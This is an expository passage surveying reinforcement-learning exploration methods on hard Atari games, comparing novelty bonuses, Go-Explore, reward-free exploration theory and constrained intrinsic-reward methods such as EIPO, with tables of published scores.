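Skiing is hard for a different reason from the other three games. The player has to ski through a series of gates as fast as possible and gets a five-second penalty for each gate missed, but the reward comes only at the end. The agent has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions affected the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

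Badia and colleagues tested several combinations of Agent57's parts, including R2D2 with a controller that could choose only the discount factor. They also reran NGU and R2D2, so some scores differ from those above.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,300 | −0.5 | 34,601 | −14,576 |
| R2D2, discount fixed at 0.9999 | 1,665 | 0 | 22,480 | −4,596 |
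| R2D2 with controller | 3,000 | 0 | 40,700 | −3,851 |
| NGU | 19,094 | 15,334 | 100,314 | −24,271 |
| NGU with separate networks | 11,540 | 15,195 | 63,953 | −19,818 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 18,756 | 79,716 | −4,203 |

None of the agents without a novelty bonus reached the human score on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or Private Eye. On Skiing, novelty did not help, and the improvement came from a longer horizon. Just fixing the discount at 0.9999 brought R2D2's score to −4,596, slightly worse than the human tester's −4,337, although Badia and colleagues write that it surpassed the tester. The same setting made R2D2 unstable on other games, so it helped to let a controller choose the discount.

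R2D2 with the controller beat the tester on 54 of the 57 games without a curiosity bonus. It scored higher than Agent57 on 44 games, lower on 11, and the same on two. Its median human-normalised score was 2,358%, compared with 1,933% for Agent57. Many of the differences are small, but they suggest that the bonus slightly lowered the score on most games.

### When the controller turned novelty down

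Badia and colleagues also plotted which policy the controller ranked best over the course of training. On Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, the controller began with novelty-seeking policies with short horizons, then moved to policies with longer horizons and less weight on novelty. On Skiing, it settled on a long horizon as soon as the agent began to learn.

These choices are hard to interpret because the controller cannot set novelty and horizon separately. In Agent57's settings, all nine policies with a discount of 0.997 or more have a novelty weight below 0.003. If the controller selects a long horizon for Skiing, it therefore also selects a very low novelty weight, whether or not curiosity was hurting performance.

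On H.E.R.O., the controller tended to select a high novelty weight throughout. Agent57 averaged 114,736, versus 49,340 for R2D2 with the controller. In 2016, a pseudo-count bonus had roughly halved A3C's score on the same game, so whether novelty helps depends on the agent and the bonus as well as the game.

The paper's discussion of these preferences does not cover Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or Private Eye, so it leaves open whether the controller also gave less weight to novelty on the games where novelty had been most needed.

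### A fixed weight on curiosity

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent could do well on the hardest games without a controller or an episodic memory. The agent predicts summaries of future screens and receives a bonus when its predictions are wrong. A slowly updated copy of the agent's own encoder produces these summaries, so the predictions improve as the agent learns the game. Errors below the recent average earn no bonus, which directs the agent to the least familiar places first. The weight on novelty stays at 0.1.

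The researchers compared this agent with the same base agent trained on game rewards alone, and with one trained on the bonus alone. The table gives the highest average score each agent reached during training, over three runs.

| Game | Game reward only | Bonus only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 160 | 5,147 | 13,518 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 1,499 | 25,176 |
| Private Eye | 5,705 | 5,496 | 33,131 |
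| Gravitar | 13,541 | 796 | 17,015 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 12.9 | 32.1 |

Adding the curiosity bonus to the game reward raised scores on nine of the ten games tested, all except Freeway. Curiosity alone beat the game reward alone on only three: Pitfall, Q\*bert and Montezuma's Revenge, where it also outscored the human tester. But on all ten games, the agent did better with both rewards than with curiosity alone, usually by a wide margin.

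Part of the improvement came from the useful features the agent learned by predicting screens, since it used the same encoder to choose actions. When Guo and colleagues used separate networks for prediction and action, the score fell to 9,091 on Montezuma's Revenge and to 0 on Pitfall. The bonus alone therefore explains much of the gain on Montezuma's Revenge but not on Pitfall.

The standard version beat the human tester on eight of the ten games, and a version that trained on longer sequences beat the tester on all ten. These games are all hard to explore, so the experiment does not show how much a fixed weight on novelty would lower scores on the other 47.

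### The same curiosity with faster learning

Kapturowski and colleagues kept Agent57's type of bonus and its controller but changed how the agent learns. Their agent, MEME, trains all its policies on every episode, not just the policy that played it. It also passes new value estimates back more quickly and ignores updates that would move an estimate too far from an older, more stable copy. MEME beat the human tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. With sticky actions, MEME needed 505 million.

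| Agent | Frames | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 200 | 274 | 5,728 | −25,261 |
| MEME | 200 million | 2,863 | 574 | 64,145 | −3,402 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 12,437 | 46,735 | 100,799 | −3,273 |
| MEME, sticky actions | 1 billion | 9,429 | 7,821 | 100,775 | −3,306 |

After a billion frames, Agent57 was still far below the human score on all four games, even though its curiosity was much like MEME's. Curiosity can lead an agent to a rare reward, but the agent also has to learn from it, and Agent57 learned very slowly. MEME's Pitfall scores varied enormously between runs, so the apparent effect of sticky actions on that game may be partly chance.

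At 200 million frames, MEME was below the human score on only three games, again Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. With sticky actions, its score on Montezuma's Revenge was 2,890 at that point. Rainbow with RND had reached 5,199 after the same amount of training, so a more elaborate form of curiosity did not give faster progress on this game.

### Does this mean that unbounded curiosity wins?

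Agent57 and MEME show that a permanent novelty bonus can be part of a very successful agent. But both agents use the game score to decide how much weight novelty gets, and they can play with a weight of zero once that scores best. Their success therefore doesn't show that an agent with unbounded curiosity beats one whose exploration serves its task.

In the NGU paper, Badia and colleagues had suggested going further by adjusting the weight during training, so that the agent would stop exploring altogether once exploration no longer improved its points-only policy. They warned that this would be difficult, because the policy may need time to learn from what the agent has already found. A controller that cuts novelty as soon as scores stop rising could therefore act too early. Agent57's random choices protect against this, but many of the resulting episodes may teach it nothing useful.

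The experiments also compared novelty with weak alternatives. R2D2 without a bonus explores by epsilon-greedy, so its failure on the three hardest games shows that dithering is not enough there, but it is little evidence about randomized value functions. Kapturowski and colleagues tried a form of approximate Thompson sampling similar to bootstrapped DQN, in which the agent kept one random version of its network for a whole episode or for 100 steps at a time. It helped slightly on some games, but they left it out because the benefit did not justify the extra complexity. They had added it to an agent that already had a strong novelty bonus, and they suggested that it might matter more without one.

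Salimans and Chen's agent beat the human score on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018 without a novelty bonus. However, it relied on a recorded human game in place of exploration, so the result does not show that an agent could have found the route by itself through task-value exploration.

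## Is Go-Explore's success evidence for novelty-seeking?

Salimans and Chen's agent needed a recorded human game to practise from. Go-Explore, an algorithm from Uber AI Labs, makes its own recordings by searching a game for new places, then trains an agent on the best ones. It scored almost four times as much on Montezuma's Revenge as the best earlier agent with a novelty bonus. This is weaker evidence for seeking novelty than it looks, because the search that produced the score used no novelty bonus and differed from earlier methods in several other ways. Most of Go-Explore's advantage seems to come from remembering promising places and returning to them reliably.

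### Two ways to lose a promising place

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, blamed the weak results of novelty bonuses on two problems, which they called detachment and derailment.

Detachment means losing track of a place worth exploring further. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. By now its network has forgotten the route through the west maze, and the bonus along that route is used up. The agent would still earn a bonus in the unexplored half, but nothing leads it back there.

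In derailment, the agent still knows the route but fails to complete it because it keeps taking random actions to explore. If a route needs 200 exact moves and the agent makes a random move that ruins the attempt 5% of the time, it arrives about once in 28,500 attempts. At 1%, it arrives 13% of the time, but it hardly explores after arriving.

In *First return, then explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argue that a bonus that grows back might not cure detachment, because the agent could lose the same place again and again. That can happen, but it is not inevitable. NGU's bonus renews every episode, and NGU scored 8,400 on Pitfall without an archive of places to return to.

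The 2019 paper also discusses bootstrapped DQN, which partly avoids derailment because its value heads' estimates differ mainly in unfamiliar places. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that detachment explains why bootstrapped DQN scored only 100 on Montezuma's Revenge, but did not test this.

### How the search works

Go-Explore groups similar game states into cells and keeps an archive of every cell it has found. For each cell, the archive holds the sequence of actions that led there, the score at that point and a saved copy of the simulator's state. The archive starts with only the opening position and grows as the algorithm repeats four steps:

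1. It picks a cell from the archive at random, with some cells more likely than others.
2. It restores the saved simulator state, which puts the game back exactly where it was.
3. It takes random actions for up to 100 decisions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored route.

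In the 2021 version without game-specific knowledge, the weight of a cell in the first step is

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}} + 1}}$$

where $C_{\text{seen}}$ counts the exploration steps that have visited the cell. A cell with a count of 3 has a weight of 0.5, so the algorithm is five times as likely to pick it as a cell with a count of 99.

This search uses no neural network and produces only a list of actions, which would fail if the game changed slightly. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore add a second phase, robustification. It uses Salimans and Chen's method, in which an agent starts near the end of a recorded game, learns to match the recorded score from there, and then starts from earlier and earlier points. The agent trains with sticky actions and usually uses ten recordings from separate searches. On Montezuma's Revenge in 2019, robustification succeeded in only 40% of attempts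 with a single recording, but in all five attempts with ten.

### Scores in 2019 and 2021

The simplest cells are shrunken grey images of the screen. Go-Explore can instead define cells by facts that matter in the game: the character's position and room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. Ecoffet and colleagues call this domain knowledge. Simple hand-written rules extract it from the screen during the search, but the final agent takes only pixels as input.

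The table gives average scores for the final agents, all tested with sticky actions and a random delay at the start. The frame totals are approximate and include every search that supplied a recording.

| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Frames | Pitfall | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, image cells | 43,763 | 16 billion | no reward found | – |
| 2019, domain knowledge | 666,474 | 11 billion | 59,494 | 24 billion |
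| 2021, image cells | 43,791 | 30 billion | 6,954 | 30 billion |
| 2021, domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 20 billion | 102,571 | 25 billion |
| 2021, domain knowledge, no resets | 97,728 | 12 billion | 20,093 | 10 billion |
| Human tester | 4,753 | – | 6,464 | – |

The score of 1.7 million is above the human world record of 1.2 million, but the search found less than that score suggests. Every level after the third is nearly identical, so an agent that can finish level three can keep repeating what it knows. The main limit on the score was the time allowed for each game.

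The 2021 version with image cells beat the human tester on all 11 hard games that Ecoffet and colleagues chose for full training. It also outscored Agent57 on seven of them, using about a third as many frames and playing with sticky actions, which Agent57 did not have. Agent57 did better on the other four: Pitfall, Gravitar, Solaris and Venture.

### Do resets make the comparison unfair?

When Uber announced Go-Explore in November 2018, researchers began to argue about whether algorithms should be allowed to restore a simulator to a saved state. Most competing agents started each game from the beginning and faced randomness throughout training, while Go-Explore's search could jump to any saved position in a game with no randomness. Domain knowledge gave it a further advantage by identifying which differences between screens mattered.

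The resets also hide much of the cost. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues calculated how many frames the search would have used if it had replayed each stored route from the start instead:

| Search | With resets | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, finishing level 1, image cells | 640 million | 33 billion |
| Montezuma's Revenge, finishing level 3, domain knowledge | 173 million | 12 billion |
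| Pitfall, full search, domain knowledge | 4 billion | 1,060 billion |

On the first of these tasks, resets cut the frames needed by a factor of about 50. With replay instead of resets, one search would have used about twice as many frames as the longest RND runs.

Ecoffet and colleagues reply that some problems require an agent to cope with randomness while it learns, but others require this only of the finished agent, as when engineers train a robot in simulation before using it in the real world. They see no reason to give up resets in the second case, and propose separate benchmarks for the two. They also argue that the skipped frames should not count, because a practical user could skip them too.

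This is a good defence of Go-Explore as a tool, but it does not make the scores a fair test of novelty bonuses, because an agent with a bonus might also have done much better with resets. Ecoffet and colleagues also concede that searching in an environment without randomness can find routes that no agent could follow reliably. Their example is a robot that crosses a busy road through a lucky sequence of moves and ignores a safe bridge further away.

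### Returning without resets

Their stronger answer was policy-based Go-Explore, the 2021 version that learns to return. It trains a network with PPO to follow a stored route from cell to cell, with sticky actions throughout. The network receives a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell on the route and 3 for reaching the last one, in addition to the game's own rewards. If the agent gets stuck, its actions gradually become more random until it makes progress. Adding randomness only where the agent needs it limits derailment.

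Policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than eight times RND's best average, so Go-Explore's success does not depend on resets. DTSIL, an algorithm from a separate team, used a similar archive and also learned to return to archived states. Policy-based Go-Explore scored about 18,000 points more than DTSIL on that game after 3.2 billion frames.

However, Ecoffet and colleagues tested policy-based Go-Explore only with domain knowledge, so the experiment answers the objection about resets but not the one about hand-designed cells. The policy-based version also scored much lower than the 1.7 million reached with resets, but the two versions differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to resets.

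### What the cells contribute

Go-Explore's results depended heavily on the choice of cells. On Pitfall in 2019, the search with image cells visited about 22 rooms and found no reward, while the search with domain knowledge visited all 255 rooms. Many situations in Pitfall look almost identical but require different actions, and the image cells merged them. With finer images, the search reached 30 rooms before it ran out of memory.

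The 2021 version adjusts the image size and the number of grey shades during the search. It looks for settings that maximise

$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{\left|\,n/T - 1\,\right| + 1}}$$

where $H$ measures how evenly a sample of recent screens is spread over the cells, from 0 to 1, $n$ is the number of cells those screens produce and $T$ is the target number. If $H$ is 0.9 and the number of cells is on target, the result is 0.9. With four times too many cells, it falls to 0.45. Pitfall's score with image cells rose from nothing to 6,954 after this change, though the 2021 search also differed in other respects.

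Even the adjusted cells can divide states too finely. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) replaced them with a learned measure that accounts for how many steps apart two states are. After a million frames of Gravitar, the original method had stored an average of 7,376 cells and the new one 381, but the new one scored higher. Finding more cells is useful only if the differences between them matter, and count-based bonuses have the same problem with similar screens.

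### Choosing where to return

The rule for picking cells is the part of Go-Explore that most resembles a novelty bonus. In the versions with image cells, the rule mainly favours cells with few visits. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues reported that such preferences could improve on picking cells uniformly at random, but they did not publish the data. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022) reports that a related algorithm did significantly worse in a maze when the agent picked its destinations uniformly instead of favouring rarely visited areas.

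On Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge, however, the 2019 search ignored visit counts. Every cell started with a score of 1. The search added 10 if the archive held no cell at the same location with more keys, and up to 0.8 for unvisited neighbours. It then divided the total by ten for each level the cell was behind the furthest level reached. The search was therefore about 11 times as likely to return to the cell with the most keys at a location as to an ordinary one.

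Go-Explore's rule for choosing which cells to explore from encodes what a designer knows about the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents rarely finished the first level because they used their keys too early. Go-Explore stored the same place with one key and with two keys as different cells, and was much more likely to explore from the second. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues found that choosing cells based on keys, levels and neighbouring cells greatly improved results on the game. A similar rule had little effect on Pitfall.

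Researchers are still changing how Go-Explore chooses which stored cell to return to. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) changes only this step, favouring cells that surround an unvisited region. It found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for ordinary Go-Explore. It did not change the score on Montezuma's Revenge, because such enclosed regions are rare there. Another variant, Intelligent Go-Explore, uses a pre-trained model to choose the cell.

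### Replacing routes with better ones

The game's score affects the search because the algorithm replaces its stored route to a cell when it finds a higher-scoring one. The 2019 version also resets its count of how often it has chosen that cell, so it is more likely to explore from there again, even though the cell is not new.

In Pitfall with domain knowledge, Go-Explore's 2019 search found almost no new rooms or cells after about 2 billion frames, but its best score kept rising for roughly another billion. So the later gains came from better routes to cells it had already reached. A search that recorded only the first route to each cell would have missed those gains.

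Pursuing the score also led the searches to a bug. In Montezuma's Revenge, one sequence of actions keeps the character in the treasure room at the end of a level, where valuable gems continue to appear. In 2019, 57 searches with image cells finished the first level, and the best route in 51 of them exploited this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those routes before training the final agents.

### Exploring after the return

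Random actions were enough for the original search, but a trained network explored better. In policy-based Go-Explore, the agent chose with equal probability between taking random actions and using its trained network to head for another cell. On both games, the network found about four times as many new cells as random actions did. The two methods did equally well at first, but the network improved as it learned reusable skills, such as getting past an obstacle.

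*First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested the value of exploring after the return, which the 2021 paper had not isolated. It switched this step on and off within the same algorithm, in small grid worlds and simulated movement tasks. Agents with the step reached more varied states and performed better. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* reported a similar result in a maze, where an agent without the step travelled to the edge of the area it had already explored but seldom got beyond it.

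### The same novelty measure used in two ways

A robotics experiment comes closest to comparing Go-Explore with a novelty bonus directly. A simulated robot arm with nine joints has to pick up an object and put it on a particular one of four shelves, two of which are behind latched doors. It gets a reward only when the object is on the right shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues ran Go-Explore's search for 20 million frames and found successful routes for every shelf. After the second training phase, 198 of 200 agents could do the task reliably.

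Go-Explore was compared with a PPO agent trained for 2 billion frames with a count-based bonus. The agent used the same cells as Go-Explore, and its bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ was almost the same as the formula Go-Explore used to pick cells. The agent never earned the reward and discovered only a fraction of the cells.

Derailment seems to be the reason. In all 20 bonus-driven runs analysed, the robot touched the object and at some point gripped it from both sides. But in 18 of them, it gripped the object less than a tenth as often as it touched it, even though gripping earned one of the largest bonuses. The robot had found the next step and had an incentive to repeat it, but could not do so reliably.

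Go-Explore and the bonus-driven agent valued rarely visited cells in almost the same way, but the bonus-driven agent had to learn how to return to a rare cell, while Go-Explore restored it instantly. The experiment therefore shows the combined benefit of memory and resets, but not how much each contributed.

In *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022) compared Go-Explore and RND on finding every place a player could reach in a video game map 1.5 kilometres on each side. Ordinary RND made little progress. When they let RND restart from the same kinds of saved positions as Go-Explore, it explored faster at first but then slowed down and finished behind purely random actions. They suggest that RND's learned behaviour did not carry over to new parts of the map. With memory and resets in place, RND's novelty reward gave no lasting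 benefit, though the study tested only coverage, on one map, with four runs per method.

The same study also compared two ways of choosing where to restart. The agent reached every place on a list faster when it favoured positions close to the listed places it had not yet reached. When it favoured rarely visited positions, it found many more places overall, including some that the map's designers had not intended players to reach. The better rule therefore depends on whether the developer knows in advance what the search is for.

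### Coverage, memory or curiosity?

Go-Explore's success most strongly supports the use of memory. All its successful versions, including the one without resets, keep an archive of cells and return to them. In the robotics experiment, a similar measure of novelty achieved little without the archive and the returns. Lifelong memory is not a form of curiosity, and an agent that explores for task value could use it too.

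The results also support searching for broad coverage when reward is sparse, provided that the cells capture what matters in the game. Coverage alone was not enough on Pitfall, where much of the score came from improving known routes. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best results used a preference for keys and higher levels, which is closer to exploring for task value than for novelty.

Go-Explore's success offers little support for curiosity as a lasting motive. In the versions with resets, the search favours unfamiliar places, but the final agent trains only on the game's score and has no reason to keep looking for new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that agents with novelty bonuses would benefit from a final phase like this, because they often keep making pointless jumps and detours. Go-Explore therefore shows that a developer can use novelty to find a solution without building an agent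 that keeps seeking novelty. It is less clear whether the search itself needs novelty. Researchers could test this by giving an agent with randomized value functions the same archive and resets, and letting it return to the cells where it is most uncertain how many points it could still earn.

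## When does seeking novelty cost more than it gains?

Unlike Go-Explore's final agent, an agent with a permanent novelty bonus keeps exploring after it has found a good route, which takes time and can lower its score. Seeking novelty does little harm while the agent has no information about where the reward is, because it has to search almost everywhere anyway. The harm grows when the agent has already learned enough to do its task, when part of the environment is random, and most of all when the agent cannot undo a mistake.

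### A bonus that is too large

A bonus can waste time even if it measures familiarity perfectly. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' example of a short and a long route, the total bonus for a ten-step route was about 3.2 times too large. Errors in ten separate estimates partly cancel, but adding ten bonuses amounts to assuming that all ten estimates are too low.

In their simulation, the short route was worth 1 on average and the long one 0. Suppose the agent has taken each route four times, its estimates happen to be exactly right, and it adds the full bonus to each:

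$$\text{short: } 1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}} = 1.50 \qquad\qquad \text{long: } 0 + \sqrt{\tfrac{10}{4}} \approx 1.58$$

The agent picks the long route, although it is worse. With a bonus of the right size, the long route would reach only 0.50.

To guarantee low regret, the agent has to multiply its bonus by a factor that grows slowly with the number of episodes. It keeps returning to the long route until the bonus there falls below the real difference of 1. If the factor has reached 2, this takes about 40 trips, compared with four for a bonus of the right size.

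O'Donoghue and colleagues tried several sizes of bonus and used the best, so poor tuning does not explain the result. But their two agents also differed in how they chose actions, since one drew random values and the other always took the action with the highest total. The example also assumes the ten rewards are independent. If they all depended on the same unknown fact, the errors would not cancel and the larger bonus would be correct.

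### Unfamiliar actions that teach nothing

A bonus can also direct the agent to the wrong actions. Osband and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with a linear bandit. Each action in a linear bandit is described by a set of numbers, and its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The agent has to learn the weights.

Suppose each action is described by two numbers and the agent has tried 100 actions, all extremely close to (1, 1). It now knows the sum of the two weights quite accurately, but not how much each contributes. The table compares three untried actions, using a standard deviation of 1 for both the noise and the agent's initial uncertainty about each weight.

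| Untried action | Distance from the tried actions | Uncertainty about its average reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.41 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The action (0, 0) has an average reward of zero whatever the weights are, so trying it is pointless. A bonus based on distance from past actions still ranks it above (1.5, 0.5), the only one of the three actions from which the agent would learn much.

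Osband and colleagues found that a bonus from a density model did not track the true uncertainty about the best action. They note that this can happen even if the agent has an ideal description of each state and an accurate density model. However, the agent in this example knows from the start that rewards are weighted sums, while an agent playing a video game has to discover such regularities itself.

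### The price of preparing for every reward

Theorists have studied how much less an agent could need to explore for one task by comparing an agent that learns a single task with one that must prepare for any task. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an opponent may have chosen to be as difficult as possible, and has to find a good policy using only the data it recorded.

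They proved that preparing for every possible reward can take about $S$ times as many episodes as learning for one reward specified in advance, where $S$ is the number of states:

$$\text{one reward: } \frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{any reward: at least } \frac{S^2AH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

As before, $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the length of an episode. The agent's policy must come within ε of the best possible return. Both expressions omit constants, and the first also omits logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states, the second is 1,000 times as large as the first.

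The extra factor of $S$ comes from how much the agent has to estimate about each action. For a single task, it mainly needs one number, the average value of the states the action leads to. If any state might turn out to be valuable, it needs the probability of reaching each of the $S$ states.

These results apply to environments with a finite number of states, episodes of fixed length and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and they are bounds for the worst such environments. In a game with no randomness, trying an action once shows where it leads, so most of the extra training data is unnecessary. The bounds therefore don't mean that an agent that seeks novelty needs $S$ times as much training on Montezuma's Revenge.

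An agent can prepare for every possible reward without exploring everywhere. Jin and colleagues' algorithm gives a temporary reward for reaching each state in turn, learns policies that reach it, and then runs those policies to collect data. It ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a small probability. If the best policy reaches a room only once in a million episodes, a reward in that room can hardly affect the average return.

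Later algorithms needed less exploration when episodes were long. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reduced the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward, rather than targeting states one at a time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a further improvement by Ménard and colleagues, who used a bonus of $1/n$ after $n$ visits instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. This faster-fading bonus did poorly on Atari in 2016, but here it led to a better guarantee. The factor of $S^2$ remained in both cases.

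### When the reward could be anywhere

Exploring for the task can save much less time if the agent does not know where the reward is. If one of 100 rooms in a building holds a key, an agent that knows which room can go straight there, but one that doesn't has to search about 50 rooms on average, whether it is looking for the key or just for unfamiliar rooms. Exploring for the task starts to save time only after the agent finds the key, when it can skip the remaining rooms.

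*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) gives a more precise version of this argument. The agent must prepare for $N$ tasks by exploring without seeing their rewards. Afterwards, it receives a sample of each task's reward for every step it recorded. The table shows the paper's comparison, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors.

| The agent prepares for | Best known method in 2020 | No method can need less than |
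|---|---|---|
| One task, with reward visible | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| $N$ tasks, from samples of reward | $\log(N)\,H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $\log(N)\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any task, with the full reward function given later | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |

The researchers' bound grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks, $N$, because the agent can reuse the same recorded steps for every task. If the reward is in an unknown one of $S$ states, the agent can treat each state as a separate task, so $N = S$. The full formula for the bound already contains a logarithm at least as large as $\log S$, so preparing for every possible location at most doubles the bound for a single task.

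Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, UCBZERO, is an existing task-driven method with the reward set to zero, so only its count-based bonus guides exploration. They showed that UCBZERO needs about as many episodes to learn one task as the original method, which has access to the reward throughout. They conclude that collecting reward while exploring may not speed up learning, and may only reduce regret. On this view, an agent that only explores forgoes reward in the meantime but does not learn more slowly.

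This conclusion is limited because the original method was not the best available. The table shows the Difference between $H^5$ and $H^2$, which is a factor of 1,000 for ten-step episodes. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) largely removed this weakness. Its algorithm prepares for a large but limited set of reward functions with the minimum number of samples needed for a single one, up to logarithmic factors. Preparing for every possible reward function still takes $S$ times as many samples.

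None of these results supports unbounded curiosity, since all the agents stop exploring after a fixed number of episodes.

### The noisy television

In the cases so far, the agent could learn something by exploring, even if it was irrelevant to the task. The standard example of a distraction it can't learn from is a noisy television, such as a screen on a maze wall that shows random static. An agent that earns a bonus for wrong predictions may stay in front of the screen forever, because no amount of training makes the static predictable.

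If each pixel on a television is randomly 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. Prediction errors in an ordinary corridor fall towards zero as the agent learns, so an agent rewarded for prediction error eventually gets a larger bonus from the television than from any familiar place.

An agent that explores for task value has no reason to keep watching the screen, and it need not get stuck there even if the rewards are random. Osband and colleagues explain why with a coin. After many flips with equal numbers of heads and tails, an observer is nearly certain that the chance of heads is about one half but still can't predict the next flip. Exploration should depend on uncertainty about the chance of heads, which more flips can reduce, and not on the randomness of each flip.

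In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) tried to build this distinction into a novelty bonus. They illustrate it with a bet on a die roll. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the result, but can fully explain it once they know what the die showed. If they still couldn't explain it, they would have something to learn about the game.

Their agent, BYOL-Hindsight, is a modified version of BYOL-Explore, the agent with a fixed weight on curiosity. After each step, one network looks at what happened and produces a list of numbers, $z$, to describe the part that was down to chance. Another network then uses $z$, the previous state $x_t$ and the action $a_t$ to reconstruct the new state $x_{t+1}$. The bonus is

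$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\big\lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t, a_t, z) \big\rVert^2 + I$$

where $f$ is the reconstruction, λ sets the balance between the two terms, and $I$ estimates how much $z$ reveals about the previous state and action. Training reduces both terms. Without $I$, the first network could simply copy the whole new state into $z$, and the bonus would vanish even in rooms the agent had never seen.

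The researchers first tested this in a small maze with no points to earn. Without added noise, BYOL-Explore, BYOL-Hindsight and RND all got past the maze's four moving blocks. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the first two. In another version, the screen filled with static whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore kept choosing to do nothing, and RND also did badly because the static produced too many different screens for it to learn. BYOL-Hindsight did as well as it had without noise.

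On Montezuma's Revenge, the noise came from sticky actions. With only a curiosity bonus, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately, and adding the game's points helped only slightly. BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms with or without the points, and it matched BYOL-Explore when actions were not sticky. Each result is an average of three runs.

Sticky actions reduced the number of rooms BYOL-Hindsight found by about 25%, but reduced its score by about 75%. Jarrett and colleagues explain that the room count includes every room the agent found during training, while the score depends on how well it plays a typical game. Sticky actions also make the character more likely to die, which makes the game harder however good the bonus is.

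Their results on Bank Heist, where the player robs banks and escapes the police, show that curiosity can still help with the task once random events no longer trap the agent. Without sticky actions, BYOL-Hindsight ended training with a higher score when it received only the curiosity bonus than when it also received points. A plausible reason is that the agent rewarded for points stayed longer in each city to rob more banks, which increased its risk of being caught. The purely curious agent left for new cities and found more banks there. The researchers expected the agent rewarded for points to overtake the purely curious one with more training.

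### Letting the score limit the bonus

Novelty can distract an agent even when its source isn't pure noise. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. The agent earned a point for every step it spent at the goal. Each episode began with dots in new random positions along the corridor, so there was always something new to see. Over five runs, an agent with an RND bonus did worse than one trained only on points.

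Their remedy, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), allows the agent to seek novelty only as long as this doesn't lower its score. Ideally, it would solve

$$\max_\pi\; J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

where $J_E$ is the expected return in points and $J_{E+I}$ also includes the bonus. Among the policies that earn the most points, the agent would then choose the one that finds the most novelty. But it doesn't know the highest possible score, so EIPO trains a second policy on points alone and uses that as the standard.

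The two policies take turns collecting data. The policy that seeks novelty learns from the reward

$$r = (1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{ext}} + r^{\text{int}}$$

EIPO raises α, which makes novelty count for relatively less, when its novelty-seeking policy seems to be earning fewer points than the points-only policy. It lowers α when the novelty-seeking policy seems to be earning more. At α = 0, points and novelty have equal weight, and at α = 4, points count five times as much as novelty. On the small map, α fell at first, levelled off when the agent found the goal and then rose. EIPO earned more points there than either RND or the points-only agent.

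Chen and colleagues then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated that, on a randomly chosen game, RND would beat plain PPO with a probability of 49%, no better than chance, and EIPO would beat it with a probability of 65%. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating an agent whose novelty bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. The best schedule differed between games. On Carnival, for example, EIPO gave novelty more weight late in training, and the score then jumped.

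EIPO also did well on the hard games where RND had beaten PPO. Its average normalised score there was 436, compared with 385 for RND, though scores varied so much that the difference may be chance. A similar method that kept the two policies close together, but did not require them to earn the same number of points, scored only 1.5. That requirement therefore seems to be what made EIPO work.

This limit has no effect before the first reward. Both policies have earned nothing, so EIPO does not reduce the bonus, and the agent can explore freely when curiosity is most useful. But EIPO's results depend on the quality of the bonus it controls, and early tests with ICM in place of RND gave less consistent gains.

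### Settling for good enough

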